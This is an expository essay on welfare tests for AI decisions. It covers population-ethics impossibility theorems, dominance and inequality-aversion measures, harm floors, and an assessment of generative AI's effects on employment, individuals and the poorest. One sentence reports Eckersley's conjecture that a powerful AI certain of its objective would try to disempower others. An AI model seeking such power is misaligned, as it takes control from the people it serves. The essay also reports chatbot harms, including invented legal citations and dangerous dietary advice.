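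Using the average instead leads to other problems. Suppose 100 people have a welfare of 10 each. Adding 100 people with good lives at a level of 5 lowers the average to 7.5, but adding one person who suffers terribly, at −10, lowers it only to 9.8. Judged by the average, adding the suffering person is therefore better than adding the 100 people with good lives. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

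Arrhenius has proved several theorems which show that no ranking of populations can avoid every problem of this kind. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents the simplest, which has four conditions:

- **Quality:** at least one population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
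- **Dominance addition:** raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** take any group of well-off people and a much lower level of welfare. If enough people live at that lower level, it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to have the same welfare, slightly above it.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and one has equal welfare that is higher than anyone's in the other, it is better.

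To see why they conflict, compare four populations:

| Population | Number of people and welfare |
|---|---|
| Small | 10 billion at 100 |
| Mixed | 10 billion at 101 and 990 billion at 1 |
| Large at 2 | 1,000 billion at 2 |
| Large at 3 | 1,000 billion at 3 |

Suppose that Small is the population whose existence the quality condition guarantees, and that 990 billion is enough people for inequality aversion to apply. The argument then has four steps:

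1. Mixed is at least as good as Small, by dominance addition. The first 10 billion people gain and everyone else has a life worth living.
2. Large at 2 is at least as good as Mixed, by inequality aversion.
3. Large at 3 is better than Large at 2, by egalitarian dominance.
4. Small is at least as good as Large at 3, by the quality condition, because a welfare of 3 is still very low.

The first three steps imply that Large at 3 is better than Small, which contradicts the fourth. Inequality aversion might require more than 990 billion people, but a larger number wouldn't affect the argument.

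Any rule that ranks all four populations must therefore break a condition. Total welfare breaks the quality condition. The average and maximin both break dominance addition, because moving from Small to Mixed lowers the average from 100 to 2 and the minimum from 100 to 1. The Pareto test again faces the non-identity problem.

### Eckersley's case against a single objective

Eckersley, a computer scientist, argues that these theorems matter in practice for anyone designing an AI system that makes important decisions about people's lives. His examples include systems that allocate doctors' time, estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and control weapons. Developers usually give such a system an objective function, which ranks all outcomes by assigning each a score. By Arrhenius's theorems, any such ranking will sometimes violate a strong moral intuition. Eckersley therefore thinks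 that high-stakes systems should not have objectives of this kind.

Arrow's theorem worries him less, because a designer may be able to compare people's welfare. (He also mentions a need for incentive compatibility, meaning that people have no reason to misreport their preferences, but this isn't one of Arrow's conditions.)

Eckersley considers some obvious ways to avoid the problem. Letting the system learn its objective from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. Combining total and average welfare requires an exchange rate between them, and a rate that seems reasonable for today's population could let the total far outweigh the average in a much larger one. Designers could also accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but he thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to accept.

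His preferred solution is to make the objective uncertain. In one version, the system leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two of the comparisons in a circle must be undecided. For example, if only the comparison between Small and Large at 3 were undecided, the first three steps would still imply that Large at 3 is better, which would decide the comparison.

In the other version, the system assigns each comparison a probability of being correct. Every possible ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition must add up to at least 1. At least one must therefore be 25 per cent or more. For a circle with *n* steps, this minimum is 1/*n*. When no option is clearly best, the system could ask a person, look for a better option, do nothing or choose at random. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

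He also conjectures, without proof, that a powerful AI that is certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that one with an uncertain objective will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of objectives.

### Does uncertainty solve the problem?

Uncertainty doesn't tell the system what to do, even if it is an honest response when people disagree about ethics. Suppose the system leaves Small unranked against both Large at 3 and Mixed, and may choose freely between unranked options. It could move from Large at 3 to Small, and then from Small to Mixed. Both choices are permitted, but together they make things worse, because Mixed is worse than Large at 3 by the second and third steps of the argument. To prevent this, the system would have to keep track of the options it had given up and reject any option worse than one of them.

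Probabilities can lead back to Arrow's problem. If a system gives a one-third probability to each of Ann's, Ben's and Cara's rankings of the three AI policies, there is a two-thirds probability that free release is better than licences, that licences are better than a ban, and that a ban is better than free release. A system that always moved to the option more likely to be better would keep cycling through the three policies. Eckersley suggests that the system should ask for supervision unless one option is clearly ahead. That would stop the cycle, but the supervisor would then face the same choice.

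Giving up one condition may therefore be a better response, at least to Arrhenius's theorem. Total welfare leads to the repugnant conclusion but meets the other three conditions, so anyone who accepts that conclusion avoids the contradiction. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agreed that an approach to population ethics can be adequate even if it leads to the repugnant conclusion. They did not endorse the conclusion or total utilitarianism.

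The signatories gave different reasons. Some argued that our intuitions are unreliable here because we can't grasp very large numbers and may imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one. Others thought the idea of a life worth living might not be clear enough to give the conclusion a definite meaning. Zuber and colleagues note that Parfit, late in his career, called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

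In the online discussion of Spears's *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), some readers criticised the statement as mostly a list of distinguished people who shared an opinion, and worried that it put social pressure on those who disagreed. Spears, one of the signatories, replied that the statement took a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other fields. The critics have a point, since 29 signatures aren't an argument, but the statement is good evidence that experts don't all treat the quality condition as essential. That makes Eckersley's theorem less threatening, though it doesn't resolve his worry about building a disputed view into a powerful AI.

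Rejecting total welfare may not avoid the repugnant conclusion. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, argue that no plausible theory avoids it once we consider adding people to a population that already exists. Suppose 10,000 billion people already exist, each with a welfare of 0. Adding 10 billion people at 100 each raises the average to about 0.10, but adding 2,000 billion people at 1 each raises it to about 0.17. A rule that maximizes average welfare would therefore favor adding the larger group, whose lives are barely worth living.

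### How many real choices the theorems affect

An impossibility theorem shows that a rule must fail in some possible case, but that case may never arise. Ann, Ben and Cara can each rank three policies in six ways, which gives 216 combinations. If all of them are equally likely, the chance of a majority circle is only 12 in 216, or about 6%. The case of Prude and Lewd is a problem only because each cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself.

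Budolfson and Spears make a similar point about climate policy, which may depend less than it seems on how we value changes in population. They cite a projection that the world will have about 10 billion people in 2050. Even if birth and death rates had moved immediately to the levels that keep a population stable, which no policy could achieve, there would still be about 9 billion, and emissions would be only about 10 per cent lower. Theories of population ethics may disagree about the ideal speed for cutting emissions, but if every plausible theory favours going faster than is politically possible, they all recommend going as fast as we can.

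Many judgements about AI may be just as robust. An assessor who compares a medical tool with the care patients would have had without it doesn't need a ranking of every possible population. If the tool helps the sickest patients most and harms nobody, it passes all three tests, whatever the assessor thinks about Arrow's theorem or the repugnant conclusion. But the maximin and total-welfare tests give different results for outcome S in the five-person example, even though that example involves no cycle and no change in population.

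Population ethics would matter much more if people created AI systems that could feel, because copying them could increase the population a hundredfold, as in the move from Small to Mixed. Developers deciding whether to create a trillion such minds couldn't assume that the main theories would lead to the same answer.

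## Combining the tests into one report

An assessor who accepts that every rule has faults can still apply several and see how far they agree. If they all favour the same outcome, she doesn't have to choose between the rules. If they disagree, she can identify the value judgement behind the difference and report it with the results.

### Adding up from the worst off

The first step is to sort the people in each outcome from worst off to best off and add up their welfare one person at a time.

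| Outcome | Worst off | Worst two | Worst three | Worst four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| P | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 33 |
| M | 4 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 29 |
| S | 1 | 7 | 16 | 28 | 43 |

Dividing each sum by the number of people and plotting the results gives a generalised Lorenz curve. One outcome dominates another if its curve is never lower and is higher somewhere. The first column is the maximin comparison and the last is the total-welfare comparison, so a dominant outcome can't do worse on either.

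In 1983 the economist Anthony Shorrocks showed why the columns in between matter. Suppose an assessor converts each person's welfare with a function u before adding up, where u rises with welfare but never gets steeper, so that a gain never counts for less when it goes to someone worse off. Then

u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ) ≥ u(y₁) + … + u(yₙ) for every such u

exactly when the curve for x is nowhere below the curve for y. Dominance therefore settles the matter for everyone who adds up welfare in this way, however much or little priority they give to the worse off.

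One such function counts each person's welfare only up to a cap. With a cap of 2, B scores 10 and S scores 9, because person 1 has only 1 in S. Without a cap, S scores 43 and B scores 30. Every function of this kind is a mixture of capped totals, so if one outcome scores at least as high as another under every cap, it also does so under every such function.

P dominates B. M is above B in the first four columns and below it in the last, while S is below B in the first column and above it in the rest. The curves for M and S both cross B's, so the verdicts on them depend on value judgments. Dominance ranks only some pairs, so Magdalou and Moyes, in *Social Welfare, Inequality and Deprivation*, describe it as a first step that other criteria can supplement.

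A higher minimum and a higher total are not enough for dominance. The outcome (3, 3, 3, 8, 20) beats B on both, but its three worst-off people have 9 between them, while B's have 12. Dominance also doesn't guarantee that nobody lost. The earlier example (3, 4, 6, 7, 13) dominates B, although person 4 loses. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) defines dominance as the Pareto test applied to the curves, and a point on a curve doesn't belong to any particular person, so the test can miss an individual's loss.

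This makes dominance easier to check than the Pareto test. The job coach's results, for example, show dominance whether the coach helped every client or harmed a third of them. Aaberge, Havnes and Mogstad (2014) compared distributions this way for a policy experiment, using a framework that can also rank distributions whose curves cross.

Measures of inequality alone are a poor substitute for these tests. *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions* (Bellù and Liberati, 2005) gives an example with five incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. Taking 2 from the richest person makes the shares more equal, although nobody gains. Hall and colleagues show that the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, can rank costs of 3 each for two people ahead of costs of 1 and 2, even though both people are better off with the lower costs.

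Comparing incomes can also mislead if AI changes prices. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) found that an income distribution that ranks higher in a Lorenz comparison doesn't always produce higher social welfare once people trade and prices adjust.

### When the curves cross

When two curves cross, narrowing the range of acceptable welfare functions can sometimes still produce a ranking. In a companion paper, Bellù and Liberati discuss extra conditions for curves that cross once. But no condition that allows both the plain total and extreme priority for the worst off can rank M or S against B, because those two rules rank them differently.

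*Almost Dominance* (2023) instead measures how close one distribution comes to dominating another, and gives confidence intervals for the result. S falls short of dominating B in only one column, by one unit, but that unit is half of person 1's welfare. An assessor who reports near-dominance should therefore also say whose lower welfare prevents full dominance.

### How much priority changes the verdict

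A more informative approach is to vary the priority given to the worse off and find where the verdict changes. The economist Anthony Atkinson's family of welfare measures sets this priority with a single number ε, called inequality aversion. Each measure is the power mean from the maximin section with p = 1 − ε, so a higher ε gives more priority to the worse off. Its value is the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual outcome.

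S and B score equally at ε ≈ 1.49. At ε = 1.5, p is −0.5, so the assessor adds up 1/√x for each person, and a lower sum is better. The sums are 2.288 for S and 2.285 for B, so B is slightly ahead.

| Pair | Better at low ε | Verdict changes at | Better at high ε | Value of a small gain at level 2, compared with level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and B | B | 0.3 | M | 1.7 times |
| M and P | P | 0.8 | M | 3.8 times |
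| S and M | S | 1.2 | M | 7.1 times |
| S and P | S | 1.4 | P | 9.6 times |
| S and B | S | 1.5 | B | 11 times |

The last column shows what each turning point means. Someone who prefers B to S must think that a small gain matters at least 11 times as much to a person at level 2 as to a person at level 10. P beats B at every ε but never ranks first, because S is best up to an ε of about 1.2 and M is best after that. If the numbers were incomes, the UK government's exponent of 1.3 would put M first and still rank S above B.

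The turning point can be much less certain than the verdicts on the three main tests. Suppose the assessor knows only that person 1's level in S is between 0.5 and 1.5. S still fails the Pareto and maximin tests and passes the total-welfare test, but the value of ε at which B overtakes S could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.2.

The zero point matters even more. Adding 10 to every level in both outcomes leaves all the gains and losses unchanged but raises the turning point from 1.5 to about 5.8, so the assessor needs a measure with a meaningful zero. Negative numbers are also a problem because, as Cousins points out, nearly all welfare functions that meet the standard conditions require numbers of zero or above.

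Another option is to weight people by welfare rank, as generalised Gini functions do. Suppose each person gets a fixed fraction of the weight given to the next worse-off person. S then beats B unless that fraction is below about 30 per cent. Adding 10 to everyone's welfare can't change this result, so this method is a useful check on the first calculation.

### Setting a limit on harm

Some people would accept a loss to the worst off in exchange for higher total welfare, but only up to a point. An assessor can represent this view by setting a limit on how badly off anyone may be, then choosing the outcome with the highest total welfare within that limit.

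| Limit | Outcomes allowed | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| None | B, P, M, S | S (43) |
| Nobody below 2 | B, P, M | P (33) |
| Nobody below 4 | M | M (29) |
| Nobody loses anything | B, P | P (33) |
| Nobody loses more than 1 | B, P, S | S (43) |
| Nobody loses more than a quarter | B, P, M | P (33) |

A floor on welfare and a cap on losses can give opposite results. M meets a floor of 4 but breaks a cap of 1, and S does the reverse. A cap is also harder to check than a floor, for the same reason that the Pareto test is.

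Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to build such limits into an AI system that repeatedly chooses between two options. Like Ge and colleagues, they describe each option by its features and each person n by a list of weights, θₙ. The system's "impact" ψ is the average, over all its decisions, of

(features of the first option − features of the second) × (probability of choosing the first − ½).

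Person n's welfare is θₙ·ψ, meaning each feature of the impact multiplied by that person's weight for it, added up. A system that tosses a coin every time gives everyone zero, so "harm" here means doing worse than under random choice. The developer's problem is then to

maximise the weighted sum of θₙ·ψ, subject to θₙ·ψ ≥ bₙ for every person n,

where bₙ is that person's floor. The objective and the limits are all linear in ψ, so standard methods can find the best impact. The highest floor that everyone can have at once gives the maximin solution. With that floor, maximising the total also breaks ties in favour of Pareto improvements, provided that everyone has a positive weight.

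### What the limit costs

Suppose a system makes equal numbers of two kinds of decision for Ann and Ben. Compared with tossing a coin, Ann's preferred option is worth 6 to her and −2 to Ben in the first kind, and 2 to her and −1 to Ben in the second. The other option reverses these signs.

| Ben's floor | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
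| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The system first helps Ben by reversing the second kind of decision, which lowers total welfare by one unit for each unit he gains. To bring him up to zero, it also has to reverse a quarter of the first kind, which lowers total welfare by two units for each unit he gains. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, each further rise in a floor lowers total welfare by at least as much as the last. A floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects, and the extra weight equals the total welfare lost by raising their floor one more unit. A developer can therefore report this loss for each floor.

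They applied their methods to people's choices in four areas. The table shows how well their basic model predicted choices it had not seen. It also shows how far total welfare would fall below the highest possible level if each decision followed the preference of a participant picked at random. Under that rule, nobody can gain by lying about what they want.

| Choice between | Correct predictions | Welfare lost by following a random participant |
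|---|---|---|
| Two patients who need a kidney | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Two responses from a language model | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Two recipients of donated food | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Two groups to save in a trolley problem | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The losses were smaller where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but disagreed about how much they mattered. In the other two sets, they often also disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad.

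Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on the language-model data from 2,387 people. Maximising total welfare, ordinary training on pooled preferences, and following a random participant each left some people worse off than random choice would have. Floors prevented harm beyond the chosen limit, but average welfare fell as the limit got stricter. Most of that fall came from a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

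These guarantees apply to estimated preferences, so they are weak where the model predicts badly, as in the trolley problems. Random choice is also a low baseline, and beating it doesn't show that a person is better off than they would be without AI. And if people know that a floor gives extra weight to anyone close to it, some may exaggerate how badly they are doing.

A softer limit lets a person lose something if others gain enough. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a version based on "public spirit", γ, which runs from 0 to 1. A loss is acceptable if

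(1 − γ) × the person's loss ≤ γ × the average gain.

At γ = 0 nobody is allowed to lose, and at γ = 1 only the average matters. In S, person 1 loses 1 and the average rises by 2.6, so S is acceptable if γ is at least 0.28. M isn't acceptable at any γ, because its average falls.

Whoever chooses the floors or γ has considerable power over the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that developers already make similar choices when deciding whose ratings to use in training. They leave open who should choose the floors or γ. A developer that profits from a low floor shouldn't set it alone. People who could fall below the floor have a strong claim to take part, and so do those who would give up some benefit to maintain it.

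### A form for the report

Hall and colleagues call for a way to certify that automated systems serve society's aims, as engineers already certify that a system is stable. A single pass-or-fail certificate would hide differences between the tests' results, so an assessor could instead fill in a short form. The form here is filled in for S and includes the uncertainty about person 1's level.

| Entry | Report on S |
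|---|---|
| Terms | Persons 1 to 5; welfare after the change, compared with B |
| Pareto test | Fails; person 1 loses between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Maximin test | Fails; the lowest level falls from 2 to between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Total-welfare test | Passes; the total rises from 30 to between 42.5 and 43.5 |
| Dominance | Neither outcome dominates |
| Known losers | Person 1, who was already the worst off |
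| Compensation paid | None |
| Deciding value judgement | S is better than B if ε is below about 1.5 (range 1.1 to 2.2) |

The entry on compensation may be the most useful to a government. If person 1's level in S is 1 and person 5 gives up one unit of welfare to restore her loss, the result is (2, 6, 9, 12, 14). This is a Pareto improvement on B, so nobody would need to choose a value of ε to prefer it to B.

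A real report would have less exact entries. For the job coach, the Pareto entry would give the share of clients harmed as between 0 and 40 per cent, and the result as "not known". The form needs that option because readers could otherwise mistake "no losers found" for "no losers". The assessor should also name any groups missing from the data and, if she is judging prospects, state whose probabilities she used.

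### Choosing the tests in advance

The main objection to using several tests is that a company can publish whichever result makes its system look best. The developer of S could truthfully advertise its total, the developer of M its minimum, and the developer of P the absence of losers.

It would also be easy to justify the choice afterwards. Hall and colleagues describe three ways for a grid operator to share out cuts in solar power when the grid can't take it all: minimise the total cut, minimise the largest cut, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the power it accepts. The first makes the most of renewable energy, the second treats producers equally, and the third avoids shutting anyone out completely, so an operator that had already seen the results could give a respectable reason for any of them.

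The best reply is to choose the tests before collecting the data and to publish every result. The assessor should also choose the baselines, welfare measures and periods in advance, because three baselines, four measures and two periods would give 24 versions of each test. She should do the same for the groups she will examine, the range of ε and any limits on harm.

A developer that can already guess who will lose could still choose terms that leave those people out, so someone independent should choose or approve the terms. No one can foresee every kind of harm. For example, an assessor might plan to judge a tool only by its users' satisfaction, then find that translators are losing work to it. She should add the translators to the report, mark the addition as unplanned, and leave the original results in place.

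## The tests applied to AI's effects so far

This section applies the three tests to generative AI, the kind that writes text and code or makes images. The population is everyone alive in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Counting everyone alive today would give almost the same group, but would leave out anyone AI had killed. The baseline is a world in which nobody has generative AI. The measures are employment, income, health and access to the technology, and the assessment covers effects up to late 2026.

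### Young people in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for US employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in total. The study divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, and compared how employment changed in each.

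Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

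The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. There was no similar change in base pay.

These figures compare employment in more exposed occupations with employment in less exposed ones, which AI may also have affected, so they don't show that AI put 19 per cent of young workers out of a job. Suppose each group would have had 100 workers without AI, and AI led eight people to take jobs in the less exposed group instead. The groups would then have 92 and 108 workers, a gap of about 15 per cent, even though everyone still had a job. In the payroll data, total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent.

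Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Employment trends in the more and less exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The next table shows how the result for 22-to-25-year-olds changes when the researchers account for other differences between occupations.

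| Differences allowed for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| Remote work, degrees and interest rates | −8.0 points |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the last figure runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so it is consistent with a large effect or none. Controlling for degrees may also remove part of AI's real effect. If AI is best at what people learn at university, it will do most harm in the occupations that employ graduates.

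Government records show a similar pattern. According to *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. But hiring there fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms can have had time to reorganise their work around it, so AI is a less convincing explanation for at least the first part of the fall in employment.

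### The case for blaming remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work is a better explanation than AI. Beginners need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder at a distance. The jobs people can do from home are largely the same ones exposed to AI, so researchers who measure only exposure to AI can easily mistake the effects of remote work for those of AI.

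Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

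Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work in the table above, but it reduced their result by less than 3 points. One possible reason is that they counted young employees, whereas Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires. Timing may also matter, because Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025 and the payroll gap kept widening until June 2026. Remote work could have started the decline and AI added to it later.

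Other evidence on timing fits this account. The economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The New York Fed also found that youth unemployment rose before AI spread rapidly, though it accepts that AI may matter more in future. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent negative effect on pay in occupations exposed to AI.

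The most recent US evidence covers the summer of 2026. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for its effects to show up. Using a national household survey, they found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They also found no significant rise when they included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate.

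This is consistent with the payroll data. A graduate who would have become a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's survey but does not appear in the exposed occupations in the ADP records. She may well be worse off without raising the unemployment rate.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites an International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies, which found that job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to those for other occupations after ChatGPT's release. The fall was not significantly larger for junior jobs. The paper also cites a German study that found no statistically significant link between AI and young people's employment after allowing for remote work and the recession.

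Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring, especially of beginners, over the next two years. In an experiment within the survey, they were less willing to use AI in place of a new recruit when the work required judgement than when it was routine. These are forecasts and answers to a hypothetical question, so they are weak evidence about jobs already lost.

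Taken together, the studies make it more likely than not that AI has closed off some jobs to young people, but they don't show whether the number is large. Remote work probably accounts for part of the decline that people blame on AI.

### Individual losses

AI fails the Pareto test if it leaves even one person worse off. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. The court established both the fine and ChatGPT's part in it. The lawyers were at fault too, but the test depends only on whether they ended up worse off. They might not have, if ChatGPT had saved them enough to outweigh the fine and the embarrassment.

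A serious injury is harder to offset. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after replacing the salt in his diet with sodium bromide. He told his doctors he had made the change after consulting ChatGPT, but they could not see the conversation, so the evidence for the chatbot's role depends on his account.

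The most serious claims of harm are allegations. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam to kill himself. OpenAI denied responsibility. The complaint sets out what the parents believe and intend to prove, so an assessor should not count the alleged harm as established unless a court upholds the claim or the company admits the facts. OpenAI's figures on users in distress cannot establish it either, because they have no baseline for comparison.

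Each case therefore leaves some doubt about whether the person would have been better off without AI. But for AI to pass the Pareto test, every such claim would have to be wrong. Suppose there are 100 unrelated cases, and each has only a 10 per cent chance of being a real loss. The probability that at least one is real is

1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997%.

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and many others compete with them for work, so 100 is a very low guess at the number of plausible cases of harm. The assessor can be almost certain that generative AI has made somebody worse off, even if she is unsure about every person she could name.

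### The poorest people

Many of the world's poorest people cannot use generative AI. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 23 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with 94 per cent in high-income countries. About 2.2 billion people worldwide were offline.

People who do have access to AI don't benefit equally. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) used records of Anthropic's Claude use in different countries between January 2025 and February 2026 to calculate an index of how concentrated the value of that use was in a few occupations. The index was close to 1 in developing economies, where a small group of professionals accounted for virtually all the value. It averaged 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income economies and was falling in many of them. AI use broadened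 more slowly in countries where English is not an official language.

These data come from one company, and people with little money may use other chatbots. The data show who saves time with AI, but not whether anyone's life is better than it would have been without it. Experiments give better evidence on that, and two in poorer countries had very different results.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 640 Kenyan business owners received either an AI adviser on WhatsApp or an ordinary business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the version of the paper, while struggling owners did 8 to 10 per cent worse, a pattern that a maximin test should detect.

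*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports large gains in test scores among secondary-school pupils in Nigeria. Pupils who attended after-school sessions with a chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who did not. But the comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours with a teacher.

Neither experiment reached the very poorest people, since someone who owns a business and a smartphone, or attends secondary school, is better off than many others in the same country. The experiments also could not measure how AI affects people who never use it, such as a family with no internet connection whose relative in the city loses a job to AI.

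We don't know whether generative AI has passed the maximin test so far, because no study cited here compares the incomes or health of the poorest people with what they would have been without AI. It has probably had very little effect on the worst-off person in the world, who may be starving or living through a war, which would leave the minimum about where it was. But this is a guess based on lack of access to AI.

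### Adding up the gains

Fan and Nguyen estimate that AI saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. This is an indication of what the time would cost at people's wages, so an hour saved by a consultant counts for far more than an hour saved by a cleaner, although the cleaner may need it more. The figure also doesn't show what happened to the time. If an employer uses it to hire one person fewer, part of the employer's saving is a loss to the person who wasn't hired.

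Saved time may also produce less than expected. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and followed both over time. It measured coding activity by commits, the batches of changes that developers save. Commits rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

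MIT Sloan reports that developers started 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases, but much less of this reached the public. The number of new apps in app stores rose moderately, and Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total usage.

Their explanation is that people still have to do other parts of the job, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, suppose that output depends equally on coding, c, and on human work that AI does not speed up, h:

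output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If both inputs start at 1 and coding rises by 180 per cent, to 2.8, output rises by only about 24 per cent. Even unlimited coding would raise output by no more than 26 per cent.

Fan and Nguyen's estimate of $2.7 trillion would fall to about $450 billion if savings elsewhere shrank in the same proportion as those in software, from 180 per cent to 30. Nobody knows whether other work resembles software in this way, but the calculation shows that an estimate of saved time can differ greatly from an estimate of extra output. Extra output, such as a new app, also adds little to welfare if nobody uses it.

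The gains also vary between workers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers, in which less experienced developers used AI most but experienced ones became more productive. Its data run only to the end of 2024, before many of the newer agents were available.

Economic output does not include everything people gain from free or cheap chatbots. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, estimated this benefit at about $97 billion for Americans in 2024. They asked people how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. This measures benefit better than price does, but it compares having AI with being the one person without it while everyone else keeps it, rather than with a world without AI.

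An assessor can't simply add the $97 billion to the $2.7 trillion, because the two estimates cover different places and dates and may count some of the same benefits. Neither subtracts the losses of people who were not hired, fell for AI-generated fraud or became ill after bad advice. They may also miss later gains, for example from medical research.

Total welfare is still more likely to have risen than fallen. Hundreds of millions of people choose to use these tools, and there is no sign of job losses large enough to cancel the benefits. In the ADP data, employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, although the sample includes only firms that survived. But an assessor who gives much more weight to losses among poor people should be less confident that the total has risen.

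### The completed report

The form from the previous section can now include a level of confidence for each entry.

| Entry | Report on generative AI, late 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Everyone alive in November 2022, compared with a world without generative AI | Chosen by the assessor |
| Pareto test | Fails; number of losers not known | Very high |
| Maximin test | Not known; probably little change for the very poorest | Low |
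| Total-welfare test | Probably passes | Low to moderate |
| Dominance | Not known, because the effect on the poorest is not known | – |
| Known losers | A few documented individuals | High as a group, lower for each case |
| Possible losers | Young people seeking work in exposed occupations | Low to moderate |
| Compensation paid | No worldwide scheme | High |
| Poorly covered by the data | People who are offline; people who were never hired | High |
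| Deciding value judgement | Whether gains to many users can justify losses to a few people | No data can settle it |

More data could improve several of these entries. To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, researchers need to know which firms adopted AI, when, and what happened to the people they would otherwise have hired. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't isn't enough, because a firm that is already growing or shrinking may be more likely to adopt it. Employers could help by introducing AI in randomly chosen offices first. Yearly surveys that include people without internet access would show how the poorest are faring, and district-wide trials could detect effects on people who don't use AI. Tracking software from the first line of code to its users would show how much of the time AI saves leads to something people value.

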